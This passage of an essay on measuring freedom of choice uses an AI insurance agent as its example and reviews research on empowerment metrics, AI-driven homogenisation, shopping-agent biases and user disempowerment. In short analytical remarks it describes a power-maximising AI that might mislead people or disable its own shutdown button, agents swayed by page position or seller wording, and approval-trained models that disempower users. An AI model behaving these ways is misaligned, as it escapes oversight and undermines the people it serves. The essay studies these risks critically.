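My example is a simple hierarchy, because each plan belongs to one type and has one feature of its own. Nehring and Puppe caution that hierarchies are a less natural model for opportunities than for some other things. Real plans can share attributes across types. For example, a network plan and an open plan might both exclude the hospital nearest Rosa's flat, which could matter more to her than any difference between them. The general formula can account for this because it allows attributes to overlap, but only if someone lists the hospital as an attribute.

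One way to make the weights less arbitrary is to connect them to flexibility. Suppose a plan either meets a need or doesn't, and Rosa will turn out to have just one need. The flexibility of a set is then the total probability of the needs that at least one of its plans meets. This is the diversity formula with needs as the attributes and their probabilities as the weights. Weighting by probability would be a sensible way to design a shortlist, but it again gives no value to alternatives that she is certain not to take.

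### Empowerment

Computer scientists have a measure of their own, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005 under the name empowerment. It is the most information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world:

E = max I(actions; later state).

Here I is mutual information, the amount that learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could act. Empowerment is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If every action reliably leads to its own outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. Rosa has log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits with the full market and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits with either shortlist.

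In this case empowerment ranks sets exactly as counting does, so Sen's objection applies to it too. Empowerment improves on counting when actions are unreliable. If the insurer's website enrolled people at random, Rosa would have no empowerment however many plans it displayed. The measure also depends on which outcomes we treat as distinct. If we recorded only the type of plan she ends up with, the network shortlist would give her zero bits.

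Empowerment appeals to people who build AI assistants because an assistant can try to increase it without knowing what the person wants. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used it to train a coding assistant. They cut human-written programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the following text was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest sufficiently predictable continuation and stop there. The aim is for the assistant to write the routine code and return control when the programmer has a real decision to make.

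In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. They also deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. These are encouraging results from a small study, but they don't show that the programmers had more control over their programs. People might like an assistant that makes fewer and safer suggestions. The training method also uses predictability to approximate empowerment. An insurance agent built this way would fill in Rosa's name and address and stop at the choice of plan, unless it could easily predict her choice. But Rosa might want to make a decision herself even when it is predictable.

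An assistant that maximized empowerment could do worse. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can either let a person reach any of four goals or give her a board of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. Over three steps, the switches give her 9 bits of empowerment, while helping her reach her goals gives her 3.7. A robot that maximized empowerment would therefore give her the switches, though she could then reach none of her goals. Similarly, an insurance agent could let Rosa choose the colour of her membership card and the date of every bill while choosing the plan itself.

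Measuring how much the outcome reveals about a person's goal doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a website enrols Rosa in an open plan whenever she asks for a network plan, and in a network plan whenever she asks for an open one. An observer who knew about the swap could tell from her enrolment which plan she wanted, but she would never get it. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version with two goals, the outcome reveals 0.9 bits about the person's goal whether the interface is working or swapped, but she reaches her goal 90% of the time when it is working and never when it is swapped. A measure that distinguishes these cases has to include whether people get what they are trying to get.

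### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that does this. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate the probability P(g) that she would reach it if she pursued it. Her power in bits is

W = log₂ Σ P(g)^ζ,

where the sum is over all her possible goals and ζ is a number greater than 1, usually 2. If she can reach any of k goals with certainty, her power is log₂ k. The exponent gives extra weight to reliability. With ζ = 2, two certain goals are worth 1 bit, but four goals that she has an even chance of reaching are worth log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

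As a test, they trained a simulated robot to increase the power of a simulated person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. The world was a small grid, so this is only a proof of concept.

Because P(g) depends on how well the person chooses, a longer list can reduce her power. Suppose Rosa is ten times as likely to pick the plan she wants, whichever it is, as any other given plan on the list. With 40 plans, she gets the one she wants about 20% of the time, and her power is 0.74 bits. With three plans, she gets it 83% of the time, and her power is 1.06 bits. Her power would be greatest with nine plans. Heitzig and Potham's formula for the ideal length is (r − 1)/(ζ − 1), where r is 10 and ζ is 2 in this example.

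This supports the common complaint that 40 plans are too many, but it doesn't follow that the agent should hide most of them. If it explained the plans so well that Rosa became a hundred times as likely to pick the right one as any other, she would have 4.4 bits with the full market and only 1.5 with a shortlist of three. A developer could also use the calculation to justify a list of almost any length, since almost any length looks ideal for some error rate. An agent that underestimates how well Rosa chooses will show her too few plans.

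So far I have treated each plan as a separate goal, so the two shortlists tie. If Rosa's possible goals are instead the types of plan, and she never makes mistakes, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits with the full market, 1.6 with the mixed shortlist and zero with the three network plans.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a closely related formula from axioms and say that Sen's capability approach inspired it. One axiom, neutrality, requires the score to depend only on how reachable a person's goals are, not on what those goals are. This makes the measure broader than that of Mitelut and colleagues, who value each goal by its contribution to well-being. Joining the rent strike counts under the broader measure even though it is bad for Rosa, so this measure is closer to her agency freedom than to her well-being freedom.

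But neutrality brings back Sen's objection to counting. Three goals that would horrify Rosa add as much to her power as three she cares about deeply. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could weight goals by how likely the person is to have them. That would help, but it gives up some of the measure's main attraction, that the AI doesn't have to guess what anyone wants.

### Where the measures disagree

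The results for Rosa's insurance are as follows. Only the last three rows are in bits.

| Measure | All 40 plans | Three network plans | Mixed shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best element, by today's tastes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Number of options | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Flexibility | 9.5 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Diversity | 80 | 13 | 33 |
| Empowerment | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Power, if each plan is a goal and Rosa makes mistakes | 0.74 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
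| Power, if each type is a goal and she makes none | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |

Flexibility, diversity and the last version of power match the judgment we started from because I specified which plans are alike, through the ratings, the weights or the list of goals. We can't get this information from the mathematics. If Rosa cares only about which hospital a plan covers, three network plans with different hospitals might offer her more than three types of plan that all use the same hospital.

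The measures also give different sizes for the loss. The mixed shortlist keeps 97% of the full market's value when measured by flexibility, but only 41% when measured by diversity. A company could truthfully publish either figure, so the figure means little unless the company also explains what it counted as a difference between plans and who decided that.

I would use flexibility to design the shortlist, because it depends on what Rosa might need and how badly a missing option would hurt her. I would still report the number and variety of the plans the agent removed, since flexibility doesn't measure what she loses if she values having the choice for its own sake.

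### Do unseen options count?

Rosa could still buy any of the other 37 plans by going to the insurers herself, so it is unclear whether the agent has changed her option set.

Rosa still has 5.3 bits of empowerment. This measure counts the unseen plans in full because it takes the maximum over everything she could do, including searches she would never think of making. Heitzig and Potham's measure instead uses a model of what she would actually do. Suppose the agent shows her three network plans, and that if she wanted any of the three other types, there would be a 10% chance that she looked beyond the shortlist and bought one. Her power over types of plan is then log₂ (1 + 3 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.04 bits, so the unseen plans add almost nothing to it.

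Now suppose the agent adds a line under the shortlist saying that other plans cover any doctor, have lower monthly bills or charge a fixed fee per visit, with a link to each type. If this raises the chance to 80%, her power rises to log₂ (1 + 3 × 0.8²) ≈ 1.5 bits, nearly as much as with the mixed shortlist. I made up both percentages, and experiments would have to measure how often people look past what an AI shows them. But the calculation suggests that telling people what a list leaves out can increase their freedom almost as much as giving them a better list.

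I think this measure treats unseen options correctly, by counting them to the extent that the person would find them if she wanted them. Still, it is a little too generous. It depends on whether Rosa would get an open plan if that were her goal, but someone who doesn't know that such plans exist may never form the goal. To that extent, her freedom depends on what the agent has told her as well as what she could find.

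### Who chose the shortlist?

All of these measures give the same three plans the same score, however the plans got onto the list. Rosa might have told the agent to show only cheap plans, the agent might have applied that filter without asking her, or the developer might have sold places on the list to insurers. Ryan (2012) notes in lecture slides on freedom rankings that the usual framework takes the available options as given and so leaves out negative freedom, which is freedom from interference by other people.

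Foster shows what this leaves out with the example of Jill, a new graduate who becomes a teacher. Her society may already have barred women from civil engineering, the career she preferred. Her village may have pressed her to want what its chieftain wanted, or an official may have chosen for her. Foster points out that even if Jill ended up in the job she would have chosen freely, we might judge the outcome differently once we knew how it came about.

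The origin of a list can also change what people choose from it. Sen imagines preferring *The Times* to every other newspaper until the government forbids him to read anything else. He might then choose a different paper, or none. This makes sense as a response to censorship, but economists usually call it inconsistent because they assume that someone who picks an option from a large set will also pick it from any smaller set that contains it. Rosa might likewise reject a plan she would otherwise buy if she learned that the insurer had paid to have its rivals removed.

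An AI that maximized a measure of opportunity could have a reason to interfere with people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might mislead people about how others will behave, if the false beliefs helped those people reach more of their own goals. They also expect the system to disable a button that would destroy it, unless people were very unlikely to press the button, because it couldn't help anyone once destroyed.

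It seems better to measure the list and record its history separately than to build the history into each option, as Sen's notation does with the alternatives. If the history were part of the option, the same plan from two different lists would count as two different options, and Sen points out that the usual consistency condition then no longer requires anything. For Rosa's insurance, the history would include who set the filter, whether anyone paid for a place on the list, and whether she can change the filter herself.

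## Does AI narrow what people choose from and decide?

Shortening the list is only one way that Rosa's agent could affect her choice of insurance. It could also show her three plans that are nearly the same, show her all 40 but put one where she is most likely to click, or renew her policy without asking. Researchers have looked for all of these effects in AI systems, mostly since 2025, though not with insurance.

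Such an effect can reduce Rosa's agency freedom, by putting her goals further out of reach, or it can reduce only her control. A finding can also show neither loss, for example because it describes what AI models write and not what people do with it.

### Do AI models give everyone the same ideas?

Suppose Rosa asks several AI models to suggest slogans for the tenants' association's banner. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much variety someone like her would get. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, had each of more than 70 models answer every request 50 times, and reported on 25 of the models in detail. They compared the answers using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, where 1 means identical.

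In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Asking a different model added little variety, since the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two models from the same developer produced the same nine words, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

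Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are hard to interpret. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues collected pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. But pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

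They also re-examined the original study's best-known example, metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 models, about 80% used the river, but the answers contained 37 different images, many of them from models that offered several metaphors to choose from. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so users can get some different ideas by asking for them.

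Neither team collected answers from people. If 750 people each wrote a metaphor about time, many of them would probably compare it to a river too. Taken alone, the results don't show a loss of control or agency freedom, because we can't tell from them whether people would have had more varied ideas without AI, or whether people take the ideas that models offer them.

Experiments have had mixed results. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who received story ideas from an AI wrote stories that readers judged more creative but that were more like each other. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), showed more than 800 people a mix of human and AI ideas before they came up with their own. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more diverse but not more creative. Whether people's ideas become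 more alike probably depends on whether they get AI ideas instead of other people's ideas or in addition to them.

When AI leads people to similar ideas, the loss may fall on others. A stuck writer who gets a usable idea from AI gains agency freedom, because she can now do something she couldn't do before. Her readers may be worse off, because they have less varied stories to choose from. The writer loses agency freedom only if her goal depends on being different. Similarly, if Rosa wants the city council to notice the tenants' banner, and a dozen other associations have the same slogan, the AI's suggestion has made her goal harder to reach.

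### What do shopping agents respond to?

An AI agent can also keep every option available but choose among them for reasons unrelated to the shopper. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to find out what influences AI agents' choices. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight types of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they made 500 versions of the page with randomly varied positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They told the agent to pick one item for a typical person who had given no particular requirements. Because the features varied randomly, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the agent's choice.

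The table shows the effect on a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The first row is calculated from the published estimates, and the researchers report the other rows.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
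| Has a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Trusting ratings and distrusting advertising makes some sense, but being in the top row doesn't make a toothpaste better. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Sellers could also exploit the agents. When a second AI rewrote one product's description without inventing features, the product's share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, and by almost 24 percentage points in one.

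For the imagined shopper, this is a loss of control only. She had no stated preference for the agent to override, and most people can give up the choice between two staplers as easily as the choice between two washing liquids. When the researchers did state a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models they tested almost always complied. (They were less reliable at spotting bargains. GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. That costs the shopper money, and it also defeats her goal if she wanted the cheapest one.)

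The danger to agency freedom comes from unstated preferences. If Rosa never tells her agent why she used to avoid one supermarket, it will probably choose by price, ratings and whatever the shop lists first. The outcome then depends partly on the seller's wording and not at all on her commitment.

Allouah and colleagues did not compare the models with human shoppers, and other research shows that people also favour items near the top of a page. But human shoppers differ in their habits, while everyone who uses the same model is subject to the same ones. Two of the eight staplers in the experiment were never bought by any of the three models. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash during the study switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to the agents people use now, but the update shows that someone's purchases can change when neither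 she nor the shop has changed anything.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, put AI agents on both sides of a market. In one simulation, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 Mexican restaurants. Each customer wanted certain dishes and amenities, such as outdoor seating, at a low price. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave fast replies a 10-to-30-fold advantage over good ones.

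The customers' agents also did worse with more search results. When the number rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. People can have trouble with long lists too, but most of the agents contacted only a few restaurants no matter how many they could see, so the extra options mainly gave them more chances to contact the wrong ones.

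Unlike the shoppers in the other study, these customers had said what they wanted. If a real customer's order went this way, she would lose some effective freedom as well as control, because the result would depend partly on which restaurant answered first. Whether she would also have less agency freedom than without an agent depends on how well she would have done by herself, which the simulation didn't test.

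### What happens when people hand over the decision?

*A matter of choice* (UNDP, 2025), the United Nations Development Programme's 2025 Human Development Report, is largely about agency. Sen helped to create the first of these reports in 1990. The second chapter, "From tools to agents", opens by contrasting AI, for which a decision is only a task to automate, with people, for whom "choice is the currency of agency" (quoted by the Islamic Economics Project, 2025). According to the foreword, people fear that AI will replace them only when they think of themselves as performers of tasks. It recommends looking for ways in which people and machines can complement each other, and says that AI's effects will depend on how people design and use it. UNDP's summary says AI can "enhance or subvert human agency".

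The argument is that software can automate the task part of a decision and deliver a result, but the result doesn't replace the agency a person exercised in deciding. This is right, but it doesn't follow that every automated decision subverts someone's agency, since Sen thinks other people can act for us in ways that increase our effective freedom. The comparison with currency is slightly off, because money is worth only what it buys, whereas Sen thinks choosing has some value whatever it gets us. The comparison is still useful for asking what people get for the choices they give up, and whether they would make the same exchange again.

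In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of bad exchanges in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In one of their examples, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment doesn't express her real position. Rosa's agent could also fail to express her position whenever it comments on a tenants' notice.

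Under this definition, deferring to an AI is not disempowering in itself. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars once you have GPS, is disempowering only if you needed the skill to see the world accurately or to act on your values. The definition therefore separates control from agency much as Sen does, although it leaves out whether the world goes as the person wants.

The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. A severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as an AI agreeing that the government is plotting against the user, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of leaving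 moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users asked for the exact words to send a partner and when to send them, then came back for the next message.

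A high grade for handing over decisions mostly shows a loss of control, because the grade depends on how much the user delegates. Someone who delegates a lot may still get what they would have chosen. Stronger evidence comes from the 0.018% of conversations (about 1 in 5,600) with signs that the user had acted against their own values. Typically, these users had sent a message that the AI wrote and then regretted it, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me".

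A person who relies on AI can lose agency while keeping most of their control. Suppose a man wants to make peace with his brother, sends a message that an AI drafted, and starts a worse quarrel. He chose to send it and could have changed every word. But he relied on the draft to help him reach his goal, and it made that harder.

False beliefs can do more damage. The researchers found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted them and often acted on them. Some users ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. Someone trying to protect his family from surveillance that doesn't exist can make every decision himself and still be unable to succeed. Most of these users kept their beliefs and expressed no regret.

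Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret something may never tell the AI. But the classifiers make mistakes, and the researchers saw only single conversations on one company's service. Friends have long written break-up messages for each other, and the study did not compare the AI with human advisers.

Users' approval is a poor guide to which of these conversations go wrong. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell well below average only when there were signs that the user had already acted against their values. Training a model on immediate approval could therefore reward it for disempowering users. Anthropic's own preference model, which is trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless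 answers, neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers on 360 test prompts. In the rated sample, the potential for disempowerment also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of changes in the models, the users or who chose to leave ratings.

### Do assistants leave decisions to their users?

The users in the conversations about relationships had asked for the kind of response they got. An assistant can respond to such a request by deciding for the person or by helping them decide. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) compared how 25 models behave in this and other situations that affect agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future by acting. They wrote 500 tests for each of six behaviours, using one AI model to play the user and another to grade the replies.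 The grading model deducted points for specific faults and converted the result to a percentage.

In one set of tests, the simulated user asks the assistant to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. The user also gives a reason for not wanting to decide, such as stress. Models scored well if they left the decision to the user. The average score was 39%, but it varied by developer: 60% for Anthropic's models, 43% for Google's, 30% for Meta's, 26% for OpenAI's and 18% for xAI's. A typical reply expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do.

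A low score here shows at most a loss of control. The user asked for a decision and can still ignore it. Someone who has thought about a job offer for weeks may even get closer to her goals if somebody just gives her an answer.

Another set of tests comes closer to measuring agency freedom. The simulated user holds a strange value, such as a strong preference for palindromes, and must choose between acting on it and gaining something conventional, such as money. The assistant scores well if it accepts the value and helps, and badly if it steers the user towards the money. Anthropic's models, which were the most likely to leave a decision to the user, were also the most likely to argue with the user's reasons, and scored lowest at 25%. Meta's scored highest, at 56%.

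An assistant that talks people out of goals because they require sacrifices would reduce those people's agency freedom, even if it let them make every decision. Rosa's rent strike is one such goal. But she has much better reasons than someone who loves palindromes, and the researchers avoided political and religious values because these involve conflicts between people's interests. We therefore can't infer from the scores how a model would treat Rosa. Also, telling someone what they would give up by making a choice isn't manipulation.

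The newest models in the study were much better at asking for missing information. Four scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored under 10%. This matters for agency because an assistant can often learn about a commitment like Rosa's only by asking.

Each of these tests used a single message from an imaginary user, so they measure how assistants behave rather than how they affect people. To check the grading, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 replies. The AI grader agreed with the average human score more closely than individual people did, largely because people disagreed so much with each other. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

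### When does AI give people more to choose from?

The restaurant simulation also produced more hopeful results. Menus don't list everything, and a person who wants to know about parking has to telephone, whereas the agents could ask with little effort. With ordinary search, most of the commercial models got their customers a better result than they would have got by choosing the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes. When a perfect search engine gave the models the three best matches, the top performers came close to the best possible result. Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules, not with real diners. If the result carries over, people would gain agency freedom by reaching options they would never have found, though those who let the agent place the order would give up some control.

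AI can give disabled people more options and let them make more of their own decisions. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, added AI descriptions of photographs in 2023. A blind man can now photograph a supermarket shelf and find out what is on it without waiting for a volunteer, or read a letter from his bank without showing it to a stranger. But he depends on the description being right, and an error that a sighted person would catch at once could change what he buys.

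An AI can also advise people who have never had an adviser, but the advice doesn't always give them more freedom. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor on WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to how their businesses performed. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did better with the mentor, while those who had been struggling did worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. All the owners kept control of their businesses, but the stronger ones gained some agency freedom because they could achieve goals they couldn't before, and the weaker ones probably lost some by following advice that didn't work for them.

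## When is it reasonable to choose not to choose?

Few people would blame Rosa for asking her AI agent to pick one of 40 insurance plans. Choosing takes time and attention that she might prefer to spend elsewhere, and some psychologists think that having too many options harms people. Some of their evidence holds up, but overall it is weaker than its fame suggests.

### Can more options make people worse off?

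In the best-known experiment, which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, shoppers at an upscale grocery store came across a tasting table with either six or 24 exotic jams. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who saw it bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who saw the smaller one. In another experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more than people who chose from six, but also found it more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7, while those who chose from six rated theirs at 6.3.

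Psychologists call this choice overload. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants in total. They measured each effect as the difference between people's responses to small and large assortments, divided by the typical spread of responses. A positive number means that more options did harm, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The jam experiment scored 0.77, but the average across all the experiments was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. When Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment with 504 shoppers in Germany, he found no overload.

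The number of options may still matter in some cases even if its average effect is near zero. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman objected in 2010 that many of these experiments include one condition designed to produce overload and another designed to prevent it, so their results cancel out in the average. Three pairs of results from the meta-analysis illustrate this.

| What differed between the two groups | Effect when choosing was easier | Effect when it was harder |
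|---|---|---|
| Whether people had an ideal chocolate in mind | −0.36 | 0.72 |
| Whether the pencils varied in one attribute or six | −0.12 | 0.81 |
| Whether people had plenty of time to pick a chocolate | 0.08 | 1.21 |

These experiments are small, and each number in the last row comes from only 21 people, so the exact sizes are unreliable. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, later analysed 99 results from 7,202 people. They found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to save effort. After accounting for these conditions, they found a statistically significant overall effect.

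Later reanalyses haven't settled how much harm extra choice does. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, and Scheibehenne and colleagues found that published experiments showed more overload than unpublished ones. One statistical correction for this bias preserves the estimated benefits of choice but reduces the estimated harm almost to zero, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true harm could still be substantial. *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload* (McShane and Böckenholt, 2017) found that the effect varies a great deal with what researchers measure, such as satisfaction, regret or whether people choose at all.

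Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. Suppose satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a turning point and then falls, and that this point is eight jams for a novice and 40 for an expert. An experiment comparing six jams with 24 could then find harm among novices and a benefit among experts. Zhang and Xu argue, from a mathematical analysis and simulations, that the pattern of conflicting results would be unlikely unless overload exists and the turning point varies in this way. This is good indirect evidence, but it can't be used to find the turning point for a particular person.

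So overload is probably real in some circumstances, and most of them apply to Rosa's choice of insurance. The plans are complicated and unfamiliar, and she has a deadline. But almost all of these experiments compare a short list with a long one, and the participant chooses in both cases. They may support giving Rosa a shorter list, but they don't show that she would be better off if someone else chose for her. The chocolate result suggests instead helping her work out what she wants before she sees any plans.

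### What will people pay to decide for themselves?

Other experiments suggest that people value control enough to pay for it. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants could bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. The researchers separately asked participants how likely they thought each outcome was, to distinguish a wish for control from overconfidence. If participants had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

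This preference is modest, since it changed about one decision in twelve. Participants chose the bet in either case, so they were paying for the outcome to depend on their own performance. That is closer to what Sen calls instrumental agency success than to a preference for choosing.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured more directly how much people value deciding. Participants could keep a decision about a risky project or delegate it to someone else, and each stated the least effort from the other person that would make delegating acceptable. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and delegating it should be equally attractive. Each option was a gamble with known odds and payoffs, so the researchers could later ask the same participant to value both gambles with no decision attached. If she valued the delegation gamble more highly, she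 had been willing to accept a worse gamble to keep the decision. The large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond what those rights earned them.

People may want only a small part in a decision. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* attributes several such results to a wish to be the author of an outcome. It cites a 2016 finding that people would use an algorithm that predicted much better than they did only if they could slightly change its forecast. This is encouraging for the design of AI agents, which could do most of the work and still give people a say. But a developer could also exploit this wish by adding a slider that makes people comfortable and changes almost nothing.

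More recent experiments with AI show that people are not always good at choosing which decisions to hand over. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Andreas Fügener and colleagues asked people to classify images and let them pass difficult ones to an AI. The participants gained less than they could have because they were poor at judging which images they would get wrong. People may therefore keep decisions they make badly and hand over ones they make well.

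Delegation can also let people avoid facing what they are asking for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead tell a machine how far to favour profit over accuracy, more than 80% cheated to some degree. Few of these people would have typed in a false number, but setting a vague goal meant they didn't have to. Rosa's instruction to look after things is even vaguer, and her agent could reasonably read into it some orders that she might not be willing to give.

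### Sunstein's argument

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that declining to decide is itself a choice, and that we should often respect it. People may want to save their attention for other things, or know they understand little about pensions. They may not want to be responsible if a parent's treatment goes wrong.

If a patient asks her doctor to pick between two treatments and he refuses because he thinks making the decision will be good for her, he overrides her judgment about how to run her own life. Sunstein calls this choice-requiring paternalism. This example is an effective reply to the view that making people choose always respects their freedom.

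The argument has limits. Requiring a choice isn't paternalistic if it is meant to protect other people, as when a court makes jurors reach their own verdict. More importantly, the argument applies only if the person really has declined to choose. Sunstein extends it to people who would decline if asked, but we can be too quick to assume that they would. He explains that people stay with defaults partly out of inertia and partly because they take a default to be a recommendation. Rosa never said that she wanted software to vote for her, and the fact that she hasn't stopped it is weak evidence that she would have said so if asked.

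Sunstein compares three ways of arranging a decision. A general default gives everyone the same result unless they ask for something else. A personalized default uses information about each person to give them a result likely to suit them, and they can still change it. Required choosing makes people answer before they can go ahead. He thinks which is best depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm mistakes do.

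Suppose 100 tenants need an electricity tariff. The standard tariff is best for 80 of them, and a cheap night rate is best for the other 20. A general default puts everyone on the standard tariff, while a personalized default based on meter readings puts 90 tenants on the right one. If the tenants have to choose, 95 choose correctly, but each tenant spends an hour deciding, valued at $10. Assume that nobody switches away from a default.

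| | People on the wrong tariff | Cost of deciding | Total cost if each error costs $50 | Total cost if each error costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General default** | 20 | $0 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| **Personalized default** | 10 | $0 | $500 | $5,000 |
| **Required choosing** | 5 | $1,000 | $1,250 | $3,500 |

When errors do little harm, the personalized default is best, and giving everyone the same tariff is better than requiring people to choose. Required choosing is best when errors do serious harm, because choosing is then worth the hour it takes. General defaults do well when people's needs are similar or when nobody has enough information to personalize.

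Sunstein sees great promise in personalized defaults because they can suit different people without taking up their time. His reservations are that they require a lot of personal information, that they can keep giving people more of what they chose in the past, and that people learn nothing from them. A company may also set the default to suit itself, which is a reason to prefer required choosing when we don't trust the company. He likes a compromise in which people must either choose or explicitly say that they would rather have the default.

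An AI agent like Rosa's could supply personalized defaults for almost everything. As its error rate falls, the calculation will favour it in more decisions, including those where errors are expensive. If the agent put 99 of the 100 tenants on the right tariff, the personalized default would cost only $500 in total, even at $500 per error. But the table omits the value people place on deciding and what they learn by doing it. The first is fairly easy to add if people can say what they would pay to keep a decision. The second is harder, because what Rosa learns from choosing a tariff may be useful to her only years later, in a dispute with her landlord.

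### Is more choice always more freedom?

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave several reasons to prefer fewer choices in his 1982 essay "Is More Choice Better than Less?" Some are the burdens that Sunstein counts, but others come from how people treat someone who has a choice. Once parents can test for a disability before birth, for example, others may hold them responsible for having a disabled child and press them to take the test. Parents can refuse the test, but they can't return to a situation in which nobody expected them to decide. Dworkin concluded that what we value for its own sake is being recognized as people capable of making choices, not having each additional choice.

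AI agents could create the same kind of pressure. If every tenant had an agent that could read a 90-page lease overnight, a court might have less sympathy for someone who signed without reading it. People who would rather not use an agent would then be worse off because they had the option.

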